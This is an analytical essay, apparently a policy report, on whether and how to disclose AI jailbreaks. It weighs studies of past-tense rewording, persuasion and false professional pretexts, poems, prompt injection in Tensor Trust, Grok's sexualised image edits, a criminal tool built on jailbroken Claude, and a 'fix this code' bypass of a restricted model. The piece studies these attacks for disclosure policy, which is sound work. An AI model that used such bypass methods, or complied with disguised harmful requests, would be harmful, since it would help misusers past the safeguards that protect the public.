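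The benefit to parents is easier to see. The Partnership to End Addiction's *Why Parents Should Be Cautious* used the findings to warn families that ChatGPT can give dangerous advice, and Vilcarino (2025) reported them to teachers in Education Week. The report also told parents that ChatGPT didn't verify users' ages or ask for evidence of parental consent. Many parents probably didn't know this, but OpenAI did, so reporting it privately would have given the company no new information.

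According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the researchers' conversations with ChatGPT. Journalists could check the claims this way without the researchers having to publish their prompts. A finder who wants to keep the wording private could offer journalists the same access.

### The past tense

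An earlier paper released even more. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that many models would answer a harmful request phrased as a question about the past. They had an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reword each of 100 harmful requests up to 20 times. On GPT-4o, the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose from 1% to 88%, and a single rewording worked 57% of the time. A second, stricter automated judge counted 65% of requests as successful instead of 88%.

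The two researchers published their code, prompts and results. They argued that extremely simple jailbreaks are a useful way to test how far refusal training generalises. They also tried a possible fix, retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests, and reported its drawback.

| Share of refusals in the training mixture | Past-tense requests that succeeded | Borderline but harmless requests refused |
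|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |

Vendors could learn from this that they could stop the trick, but that a crude fix would also block many legitimate questions. Publishing that trade-off helped every vendor, including those the researchers would not have thought to contact.

The paper doesn't say whether any vendor used the fix. A later version found that the trick still worked on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% of requests to o1-preview, two OpenAI models from September 2024. OpenAI had added a filter that blocked 78% of the direct requests on average, but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The answers were often less specific than before, so these success rates overstate the danger. OpenAI may also have done much of these models' training before the paper appeared in July.

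Some evidence suggests that vendors catch up with published attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried an older, public set of nonsense strings that cause models to comply. These worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. The researchers took this as a sign that newer models can be patched against known attacks. However, the strings had been tuned on another model and might have failed on GPT-4o even if OpenAI had done nothing to block them.

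Withholding the past-tense prompts would have achieved very little. The researchers saw little value in using a model more advanced than GPT-3.5 Turbo to write them, and anyone who has read the paper's title can write similar ones by hand.

### Persuasion and professional excuses

Other published bypasses rely on methods that people have long used on each other. In July 2026, Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* described research by Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School and elsewhere, who tested whether tactics that persuade people also work on models from three leading AI companies. The first version of the study, from 2025, tested seven tactics, such as appeals to authority, on GPT-4o mini alone. On average, the tactics raised the model's compliance with two objectionable requests from about 33% to 72%. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author,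 has taught these tactics in popular books since the 1980s, so the study revealed only that they also work on chatbots.

Vendors don't necessarily block a professional excuse after it is published. The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), an article reprinted from The New York Times, reports that the security company LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by claiming to be testing the network's defences. LayerX told Anthropic, but the bypass still worked weeks later. The article points out that blocking it might stop criminals but could also keep companies from testing their own networks. An Anthropic spokeswoman replied that getting past one layer of protection doesn't get a user past the others.

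If Anthropic left the bypass open deliberately, a longer embargo wouldn't have produced a fix. Customers at least learn from publication that Anthropic is relying on its other safeguards here, mainly account monitoring. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, expects many attacks to force AI companies to reconsider.

Several groups have found the false-purpose bypass independently, so keeping it secret would protect very little. *ADVERSA* and Schoene and Canca's study both report it, and The Irish Times mentions researchers at the University of Technology Sydney who got a model to plan a disinformation campaign by presenting it as an exercise.

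### The poems

The case for secrecy looks stronger for a trick that fewer people would think of. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests written as verse on 25 models from nine companies. The researchers belong to Icaro Lab, a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and the company DexAI. Their 20 hand-written poems, in English and Italian, got an unsafe answer 62% of the time. The rate was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for GPT-5 nano, one of the smallest models tested.

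To test whether this depended on skilful writing, they had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test into verse. Unsafe answers rose from 8% for the original prose to 43% for the poems. A panel of three models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The panel counted answers that willingly engaged with a harmful request as unsafe even if they were useless, so the rates measure how often a model cooperated and may overstate how much it helped.

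Bisconti and colleagues published their success rates and a description of the method but withheld the poems. They printed a harmless verse asking how to bake a cake as an illustration. They told WIRED (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025) that the real poems were too dangerous to share and that writing them was "probably easier than one might think". Farrant reports in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* (2025) that they also withheld the poems because others could easily replicate them.

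This reasoning has the same weakness as the decision in *ADVERSA*. If almost anyone can write such a poem, keeping 20 of them secret will stop few people. One of the researchers, Federico Pierucci, told DW in *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that they had no specialist writer and might be "terrible poets", which further weakens the case for secrecy. In their defence, a finished poem saves a careless or impatient person the work of writing one. Several of these poems also contained requests about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, where even a small risk may justify caution.

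The lab also offered its full dataset to every company before publishing. By 1 December 2025 only Anthropic had responded, saying it was reviewing the study (Farrant). The other companies may have read it without replying, but the lab had no sign that they would use the material it was withholding from the public.

Customers and regulators got useful information without seeing the poems. A business choosing a model could see that prompts converted into poems worked about 5% of the time on Anthropic's models, 9% on OpenAI's and 72% on DeepSeek's. If the results had gone out as nine private reports, each company would have learned only about its own models.

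Discussing the implications for regulators, Bisconti and colleagues argued that a model can pass a standard safety test and still fail when someone rewrites the same questions in another style. MLex, a regulatory news service, covered the study alongside the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, which had applied since August 2025 but which the European Commission could not enforce until August 2026. The Commission and six of the companies had no immediate comment.

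### Can anyone check a result without the prompts?

The lab repeated its own experiment in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026). One open model, Qwen3-14B, gave unsafe answers to 47% of the converted poems, compared with 10% of the same requests in prose. This supports the original finding, but most of the researchers had worked on the first study, and they used the same kind of automatic conversion. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a paper from outside the lab, applied the idea in Portuguese within weeks, so other researchers could pursue it without seeing the poems.

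But they could not check the 62% figure. The lab tried each poem only once on each model, so each model's score rests on 20 answers. The paper calls them the "Top 20" poems, which suggests the lab may have chosen the best from a larger set. If so, the average poem would have done worse. Only someone with the whole collection could find out. The results for the 1,200 converted requests are more reliable because nobody picked the successful ones.

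The lab also disclosed more over time. Sorokoletova and colleagues say they did not release a reusable set of attacks, but their paper includes the instruction they gave DeepSeek-R1 to turn requests into verse, which the 2025 paper had only described. Someone with a list of harmful requests could use that instruction to produce new poems automatically, which is arguably more useful to an attacker than the original 20 poems. Researchers who withhold prompts should also consider whether their appendix explains how to make more.

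### A claim with nothing to test

On 24 July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing working bypasses, decided to withhold a technique described as universal, despite doubting that releasing it would add any danger. That doubt makes the decision harder to explain than that of the poetry researchers, who withheld their prompts because they thought them dangerous.

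An announcement like this warns the public that a model's safeguards may be weak, but gives outsiders no way to judge how weak. "Universal" might mean that a technique works on every harmful request, on every model, or only on the requests and models its finder tried. The poetry study at least included enough detail for others to try the idea.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a finder is silent out of caution or self-interest. According to The Irish Times, some people hoard new jailbreaks so they can use them before AI companies fix them. A finder who has told the vendor can reduce this doubt by saying so and giving the date.

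### Ways to share part of a finding

One compromise is to publish the technique but share the working prompts only with vendors and trusted testers. The poetry researchers did roughly this.

The same lab did something similar in its next study, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), which hid harmful material in short stories and asked 26 models to analyse them. The models gave unsafe answers 71.3% of the time. The researchers published the structure of the stories without the harmful content, so that readers could understand the attack but not copy it directly. This is only a partial barrier, because the structure was the new part and an attacker would supply their own harmful content.

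A finder could also provide the prompts on request, which would let a university check a surprising result. As with 0DIN's paying customers, though, every new recipient could leak the prompts, and someone has to decide who qualifies. Hobbyists and small firms may find it hard to prove that they are trustworthy. To avoid handing over a file, a finder could instead run the prompts during a video call or let a journalist inspect the recordings, as the Associated Press did.

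A cryptographic commitment helps a finder who wants to reveal nothing yet, but prove later what they had. It works in three steps:

1. The finder puts the prompts, model names, dates and answers in a file and adds a long random string.
2. A standard formula called a hash function turns the file into a short code, which the finder publishes. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file.
3. When the finder eventually releases the file, anyone can run the same formula on it. If the result matches the published code, the file hasn't changed since that date.

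The random string is especially important for a simple bypass. Without it, someone could run likely prompts through the formula and look for a match. This might work if the file contained a single obvious sentence, though it would be hopeless for a long technical attack.

A commitment proves that a file existed, but not that its contents are true. The finder could have invented the answers, which an independent tester could check by running the prompts and adding a signed result to the file. The finder could also have published dozens of codes and later opened only the one that looked impressive. To prevent this, the finder should say in advance how many commitments they have made.

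A commitment would have helped Shane Jones only a little when OpenAI denied that his DALL-E 3 technique worked, because he would still have had to reveal the file to make his case. He could have used it afterwards to prove that he hadn't altered the technique since reporting it. For Pliny, a commitment could eventually show that the technique existed in July 2026, but showing that it was universal would take tests on many requests and models.

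### What withheld wording protects

If a bypass can be described in one sentence, the exact prompts are worth withholding only if they work much better than prompts a reader could write from that description. The poetry study allows a rough comparison between its hand-written poems, which represent the withheld prompts, and its automatically converted ones, which represent what someone might produce from the idea with help from another model.

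| Model | Hand-written poems | Converted requests | The same requests in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 77% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 67% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 34% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 10% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| All 25 models | 62% | 43% | 8% |

Against DeepSeek V3.1, knowing the idea was nearly as useful as having the finished poems, so publishing the poems would have given attackers little extra help. Against the two Claude models, the hand-written poems worked about five or six times as often as the converted ones, so withholding them may have had some value.

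The true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one. The hand-written poems covered different subjects, and the lab may have selected the best ones. The converter also had five of the lab's poems as examples of style, which a member of the public would not have.

An attacker can also make up for weaker wording by trying again. If each new version of a request had an independent 10% chance of working, seven attempts would give about an even chance of success. This overstates the attacker's odds, since some requests would fail every time, but seven attempts take only a few minutes. Extra attempts do make a ban more likely, so withholding good wording protects most when the vendor monitors its users, and very little when people run a model on their own computers.

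Secrecy is also of limited use because an attacker who never sees the lab's poems can try many other forms. Sorokoletova and colleagues removed and added features of the poems and found that no single one, such as rhyme, was necessary. Bisconti and colleagues say that a vast range of cultural forms could disguise a harmful request, probably too many for vendors to block one pattern at a time.

Before deciding what to publish, a finder can test how easily the bypass can be reproduced from a one-sentence description. They could give the description to a colleague who hasn't seen the prompts, or to a cheap language model, and count how many attempts it takes to get past a refusal. The past-tense trick would be easy to reproduce, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's first rewording worked more than half the time on GPT-4o. Withholding the prompts for a bypass like that mainly inconveniences people who want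 to check the result. If the colleague or model fails repeatedly, the exact wording is worth protecting until the vendor has had time to respond.

Researchers may also need to withhold the description of a bypass. Few people would have thought of putting a dangerous request into verse, but the poetry paper's title revealed the idea. Delaying the paper would have done more than withholding the poems to keep the bypass from attackers while vendors worked on a fix.

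## Does publishing a simple bypass help people who would misuse it?

Researchers who publish a jailbreak often argue that it gives attackers almost nothing, because people determined to misuse a model would find a bypass anyway and could get the same help elsewhere. Zou and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They automated the search for strings of text that get chatbots to comply with harmful requests, and published the method in full after telling the companies that hosted the large closed models. They wrote that the method was straightforward, that similar ones had appeared before, and that "any dedicated team" would eventually discover it. Since hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, they expected the added harm to be small "for the time being", but they expected the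 risk to grow once models began to take actions on their own, which many now do.

Researchers still use this argument. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) presents another automated attack and defends its release by arguing that it "only provides marginal risk over existing jailbreaks". The researchers plan to release their code but not finished prompts, because using those would take no skill or computing power. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of published attacks, argues that a clear guide to the literature helps defenders more than adversaries, who would be willing to read several dozen papers anyway. It describes how the attacks work but leaves out the prompts.

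These arguments are about skilled and patient attackers. Someone who wants help with a scam message probably won't read several dozen papers, but might copy a trick from a news story. Withholding the finished prompts also protects little when the bypass is in plain language.

The argument is also weaker when many researchers rely on it, since each new jailbreak adds little to what is public partly because other people have already published theirs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the many universal jailbreaks found in two leading models combined simple techniques that were already public. Each technique may have looked harmless to publish by itself.

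### How much sooner would a fix have to come?

Publishing may still reduce harm overall if it gets the vendor to act sooner. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much sooner that would have to be. It uses three quantities:

- q is the share of would-be misusers who find the bypass unaided.
- s is the share of the rest who learn it from the publication.
- T is the time until the vendor fixes it, which may differ between a public and a private report.

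Suppose there are 1,000 would-be misusers and each does the same harm per day. After a private report, 1,000 × q of them have the bypass. After publication, the number rises to 1,000 × (q + (1 − q)s). Multiplying each number by the time to a fix gives the total harm, so publishing does less harm only if:

T(public) / T(private) < q / (q + (1 − q)s)

If q is 0.9 and s is 0.5, 900 people have the bypass after a private report and 950 have it after publication. Publication makes up for the extra 50 if it brings the fix about 5% sooner. If q is only 0.1 and s is still 0.5, 100 people have the bypass after a private report and 550 have it after publication, so the fix has to come about 82% sooner to make up for the extra 450.

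| Find it unaided (q) | Others who learn it from publication (s) | Break-even ratio | Public fix needed within, if a private fix takes 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.95 | 43 days |
| 50% | 50% | 0.67 | 30 days |
| 10% | 50% | 0.18 | 8 days |
| 10% | 10% | 0.53 | 24 days |

If the vendor never fixes the bypass, the harm lasts just as long whether or not anyone publishes it, and publication can only add misusers. Publishing is then justified only if it warns others who can protect themselves, such as parents or business customers.

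The harm each person can do multiplies both sides equally, so it cancels out of the formula. A bypass that produces rude jokes therefore has the same break-even point as one that produces weapons instructions, though a mistake about the second would do far more harm. If misusers could get the same answers elsewhere, the bypass lets each of them do almost no additional harm, and the timing of publication hardly matters.

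Some of the model's simplifications make publication look better than it is. In the model, everyone who would find the bypass unaided has it on the first day. In practice, people find it gradually, so fewer misuse it early in an embargo. The model also uses a fixed number of would-be misusers, although publicity may interest people who had never considered misusing a chatbot.

Other simplifications bias the model against publication. It covers only one vendor, but a public report may also lead to fixes at companies that would never have received a private one. It assumes that private reports never leak. It also treats people who copy a bypass as equally dangerous as those who discover it, though copiers may be less capable or persistent. The formula can't determine whether to publish, but it shows that a finder needs some idea of how many people would find the bypass on their own.

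### How many people would find it anyway?

Ordinary users can invent jailbreaks when they try. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study in which 92 people from varied backgrounds wrote jailbreak prompts, which included previously undocumented patterns. This suggests a fairly high q, especially because a misuser needs only one working bypass and gains little from reading about another.

However, the participants were in a study about jailbreaks, so they knew that refusals could be overcome and had a reason to keep trying. They also used the models of the time. Most excuses fail on a well-defended model, so fewer people will find one that works, and a published bypass becomes more useful to those who don't.

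Creo and colleagues describe users as "stuck" at about the complexity of ordinary conversation, which implies a high q for a false excuse and a low q for anything much cleverer. They also followed one large collection of conversations over time. The chatbots' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the researchers attribute to model updates. Users' messages did not become noticeably more toxic, as they might have if published jailbreaks had drawn in many new misusers. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because a toxicity score can miss a lot.

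A method that is easy to use may not be easy to discover, as thefts of Kia and Hyundai cars show. The two companies sold millions of cars in the United States without an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. From 2021, social media videos showed a simple way to start these cars, and thefts of them rose sharply in many cities. Some of the cars had been on the road for about ten years by then, so few thieves seem to have worked out the method themselves.

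The companies later offered a free software update, but it protected only the cars whose owners had it installed. A chatbot company can change its model or filters for every user at once, so publicizing a jailbreak may do harm for a shorter time.

A finder can roughly estimate q by asking several people to get past the same refusal without a hint. Giving them a one-sentence description would instead test how easily they could copy the bypass. A mild request is enough. It also helps to record how many attempts each person makes, since someone with a strong motive will make more.

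### How copied jailbreaks spread

Most published jailbreaks don't spread widely. *Do Anything Now* sorted its collection of jailbreak prompts from 2022 and 2023 into 131 groups with similar wording. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small groups, on two sites or servers over 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sites or servers, and 208 days.

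The researchers suggest that people keep sharing and adapting the prompts that work. According to Piet and colleagues, the website JailbreakChat let users vote on whether a prompt worked and listed the most popular ones first. A site like that raises s, because a reader can find a working prompt without testing dozens.

Publication also helps vendors find the prompts. Members of one group described in *Do Anything Now* asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Those prompts took 142 days to get from the chat service Discord to the forum site Reddit. The oldest and most widely shared group of prompts stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because vendors kept patching it. Misusers who try to keep a jailbreak secret evidently expect it to stop working sooner if it becomes public.

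These prompts were also much longer than a simple false excuse, averaging 555 tokens, or several hundred words, and they often gave the model an elaborate character to play. Few people would write such a prompt from scratch, though anyone could paste one. Someone who has thought of a one-line excuse has much less need to copy anything, so the spread of long prompts is weak evidence of how many people would learn a simple excuse from a publication.

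Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured copying more directly in *What Victims Take Away*. They studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player writes instructions for a language model that guards a virtual bank account. Players attack each other's accounts by sending text meant to trick the model into granting access. They can read every attack on their own account and see whether it worked. These attacks are prompt injections, which differ from jailbreaks, but both are text that anyone can copy.

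Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating in the game but had never reached them. They also copied quickly. Of all the reuse of successful attacks over two weeks, 81% happened on the first day. An embargo that ends a day before the fix could therefore lose much of its value.

The 10% figure probably understates s, because s covers only people who want to misuse the bypass. In most cases, the player who received an attack didn't attack anyone during the following week. Among those who did, a successful attack was about 31 percentage points more likely to be reused than a failed one. Even with s at 0.31 instead of 0.5, a public fix has to come about 74% sooner than a private one when q is 0.1.

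Copying also made attackers more effective. Attacks that players had received before first using them made up 8.9% of attempts but 23.2% of successful hijacks. They worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for attacks that the player was the first to use. The gap is partly because players mostly copied attacks they had already seen succeed.

The same records also helped the victims. Beaten players who returned within a week changed their defence in 78% of cases. Where a comparison was possible, similar attacks then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against them than against other players. Chen and colleagues suggest first showing victims a summary of the technique, and the full text only after they have changed their defence. They acknowledge that a summary may still teach the technique, and players did try variants of attacks that had nearly worked.

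Almost none of this copying came from new attackers. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six made their first attack with a text they had received. But the game can't show whether publicity recruits attackers outside it, because attacking is a normal part of play and the stakes were virtual money. Its models also date from 2023.

### Grok's image edits

Events on the social network X in January 2026 suggest that making misuse visible can lead many more people to try it. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI let users edit images by publicly asking its chatbot, Grok, which posted the results as public replies. Users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. On 31 December, Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made with Grok.

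Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted images of men and children, estimated just over three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

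Many of these users needed no jailbreak because Grok did what they asked, but others tried to evade its safeguards. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an audit of 43 incidents that identified substitute terms people used to do this. No researcher's disclosure caused the surge, but the surge is still evidence of what happens when a harmful request is easy to make and everyone can see that it works.

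Some users apparently copied each other's prompts. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, found similar or repeated language in more than half of the requests it collected, including dozens of nearly identical prompts. Some of those users may have arrived at the wording independently, because there are few short ways to ask for the same thing, but this explains the nearly identical prompts less well.

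X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week, it announced that Grok's X account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rule didn't cover Grok's separate app or website.

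To see what remained, Fontana and colleagues sampled about 50,000 public conversations from February and March in which Grok produced an image. In about 3% of them, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. This figure can't be compared directly with the January estimates, which counted images by their content rather than by what the user asked for. But the activity had become concentrated, with 170 people who made repeated requests accounting for 56% of the cases, and nine of those people for 20%.

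The restrictions probably deterred casual users more than persistent ones. CIR argues that blocking key phrases could quickly stop much of the abuse, which is plausible for copied prompts. Fontana and colleagues point out that many of the edits look innocent individually and become sexual only in combination, which makes persistent users harder to stop by blocking phrases.

Publicity also brought pressure from outside the company. Several governments opened investigations, as did the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on the duties of online platforms. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argued in December that the case would show whether regulators can enforce the rules they already have. An investigation that ends many months after the surge can still prevent the next one, but it doesn't shorten T for the people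 in the January pictures.

### Could misusers get the same help elsewhere?

Tools for making sexualised fakes existed long before Grok could edit photographs. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for these fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images aren't equivalent, but Grok produced millions of such images in days. Fontana and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps Grok removed. People previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the image in private and then post it somewhere else, whereas on X they could do all of this with one public reply.

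So even when a similar service exists, some people who would misuse it may not go to the trouble of using it. Switching may be less trouble with text chatbots, since someone refused by one can open another in a minute. Some older models needed no bypass. In the tests in *Do Anything Now*, five of the six models answered between 41% and 60% of forbidden questions on average when asked directly, and the sixth, an open model called Dolly, answered 86%.

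On subjects such as political lobbying, the models sometimes complied less often with a jailbreak than without one, because a badly designed prompt led them to refuse. Jailbreaks can also make answers less useful, as the past-tense trick did on newer OpenAI models, so high success rates can exaggerate uplift. A short false excuse probably reduces quality less than an elaborate disguise does, because it leaves the question almost unchanged.

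For minor requests, a search engine may give the same information, and OpenAI's bounty rules already exclude such cases. But a chatbot's answer may save a novice time by adapting that information to a particular target or correcting a mistake. Checking that each fact is available online wouldn't measure this help, so a fair comparison would give one group a search engine and another the jailbroken model, then see who completed the task.

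The claim is least convincing for help that is hard to find anywhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think jailbroken models may already be able to help with chemical or biological weapons. Even a slow, partial answer about such weapons may matter, whereas a mediocre scam message adds little to the many already in circulation.

### What criminals and armed groups have done

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They also mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. They give these examples briefly and don't say where either group learned its methods.

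If the report about Boko Haram is right, it is evidence that not every misuser finds a bypass alone, because a group has little reason to teach a skill that all its members would pick up anyway. One member who reads a publication could also pass the method to many others who never see it.

*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a case researched by the security company Cato Networks. On 31 March 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim posted a forum tutorial with six methods for bypassing Claude's safeguards. Another member replied with technical details confirming that the methods worked. By 21 June, Trim had returned with a product that scanned websites for weaknesses and had the jailbreaks built in. Trim claimed to have paid a reseller $4 for access to Claude, so the threat of losing an account would have been little deterrent.

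At least one of the six methods involved posing as a legitimate security professional. Several research groups have reported similar excuses, but criminals could easily have thought of this one themselves. Mascellino doesn't trace the methods to any earlier publication. The clearest link to leaked material is in a different part of the product, a prompt that Trim said came from Claude Fable 5's leaked hidden instructions. Cato's researchers said knowing the exact wording of such instructions helps an attacker work around each clause.

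The tutorial also recommended other models to use when Claude refused, which supports the claim that misusers can go elsewhere. But Trim still built the product around Claude and used a cheaper model to write the reports, so the jailbreak was apparently still useful despite the alternatives.

The case shows that criminals share methods on forums that most vendors' customers will never read. If a bypass is already on such a forum, q is high among the forum's users, and an embargo mainly keeps the bypass from everyone else. But a finder usually can't tell whether a bypass has reached one of these forums, and a seller's claims about how well it works are advertising.

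### When publicity brings a faster fix

Whether publication speeds up a fix depends mostly on what the vendor would have done with a private report. Piet and colleagues showed that a vendor could retrain a filter every week. If a vendor would fix a privately reported bypass within 14 days, and q is 0.1 and s is 0.5, publishing it would do less harm only if the vendor then fixed it within about two and a half days. Few companies could safely change a widely used filter that quickly, so a finder with a responsive vendor has a strong reason to wait before publishing.

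Publishing a bypass can do less harm than reporting it privately when the vendor is unresponsive. X first restricted Grok eight days after Musk's post. With the same q and s, publishing that leads to a fix in eight days does less harm than a private report only if the private report would have taken more than 44 days to produce one. Several of the private reports described earlier went at least that long without a confirmed fix. Microsoft also made visible changes to Copilot Designer only after press coverage.

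Publicity may not work as quickly for every simple bypass as it did in those cases. Journalists are more likely to cover disturbing pictures than another pretext that gets a model to write a scam message, and a vendor can ignore a post that few people read, even if misusers on a jailbreaking forum copy it. Before publicizing a bypass because the vendor hasn't responded, a finder should consider whether the vendor's customers, or anyone else with influence over it, will notice.

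## What happened when a simple bypass was reported to the US government?

In June 2026, senior US officials heard about a simple bypass of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, and about a day later the model was offline worldwide.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use such models to find flaws in their own software. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models this good at hacking were too dangerous to release to the public without such protection.

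### How the report reached the White House

By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a member of Glasswing, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In *The week that changed AI*, the fullest account of what followed, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's.

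Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives differing accounts of Friday. An official said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison, whose script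 was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (The Next Web, 2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) collected further claims from other news outlets. Much of the story relies on anonymous sources.

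| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Amazon researchers found the bypass | Anthropic, publicly |
| Amazon told Anthropic about it | Herrera and Nolan, without naming a source |
| Jassy told the White House, then Bessent | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, quoted by Herrera and Nolan |
| The government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model | One unnamed source in Politico, cited by Nolan |
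| At least five other companies also called officials | Unnamed sources in Axios |
| Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Sacks, publicly; an unnamed source close to Anthropic disagrees |
| A Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass | Unnamed sources in Semafor, which could not establish the evidence, cited by Nolan |

Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions, so it is unclear whether Amazon went over Anthropic's head or answered a question from the government. The lesson for someone who finds a bypass depends on which happened.

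### What the bypass did

Anthropic gave the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 declined to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its patches into scripts for testing them.

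Programmers routinely ask models to fix code, so many people could get past this refusal without realizing it. Moussouris doesn't consider it a bypass. She thinks finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders.

A model must find a flaw before it can repair it. The worry is that an attacker could use the same process to spot weaknesses, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*.

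Anthropic's first description of the results was milder than its second. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said the technique had identified a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that the model had, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code may have been one of the test scripts Moussouris described, since a common way to check a repair is to try the attack again. Still, officials who had the Amazon report had some reason to think Anthropic was playing down the results.

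### Did it give attackers anything new?

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could do the same work without a bypass. It later published its own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried (at least eight, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5) could reproduce the one exploit.

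About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, according to Kahn. They wrote that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter shows how practitioners regard this kind of work, but it isn't an independent check of the finding, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the flaws in the paper, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could do. The researchers used known flaws, so their results can't show whether the same request would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a model of its class can find. A simple test would be to ask Fable 5 to repair a program with a flaw that weaker models have missed, and see whether it fixes that flaw. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't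 describe such a test.

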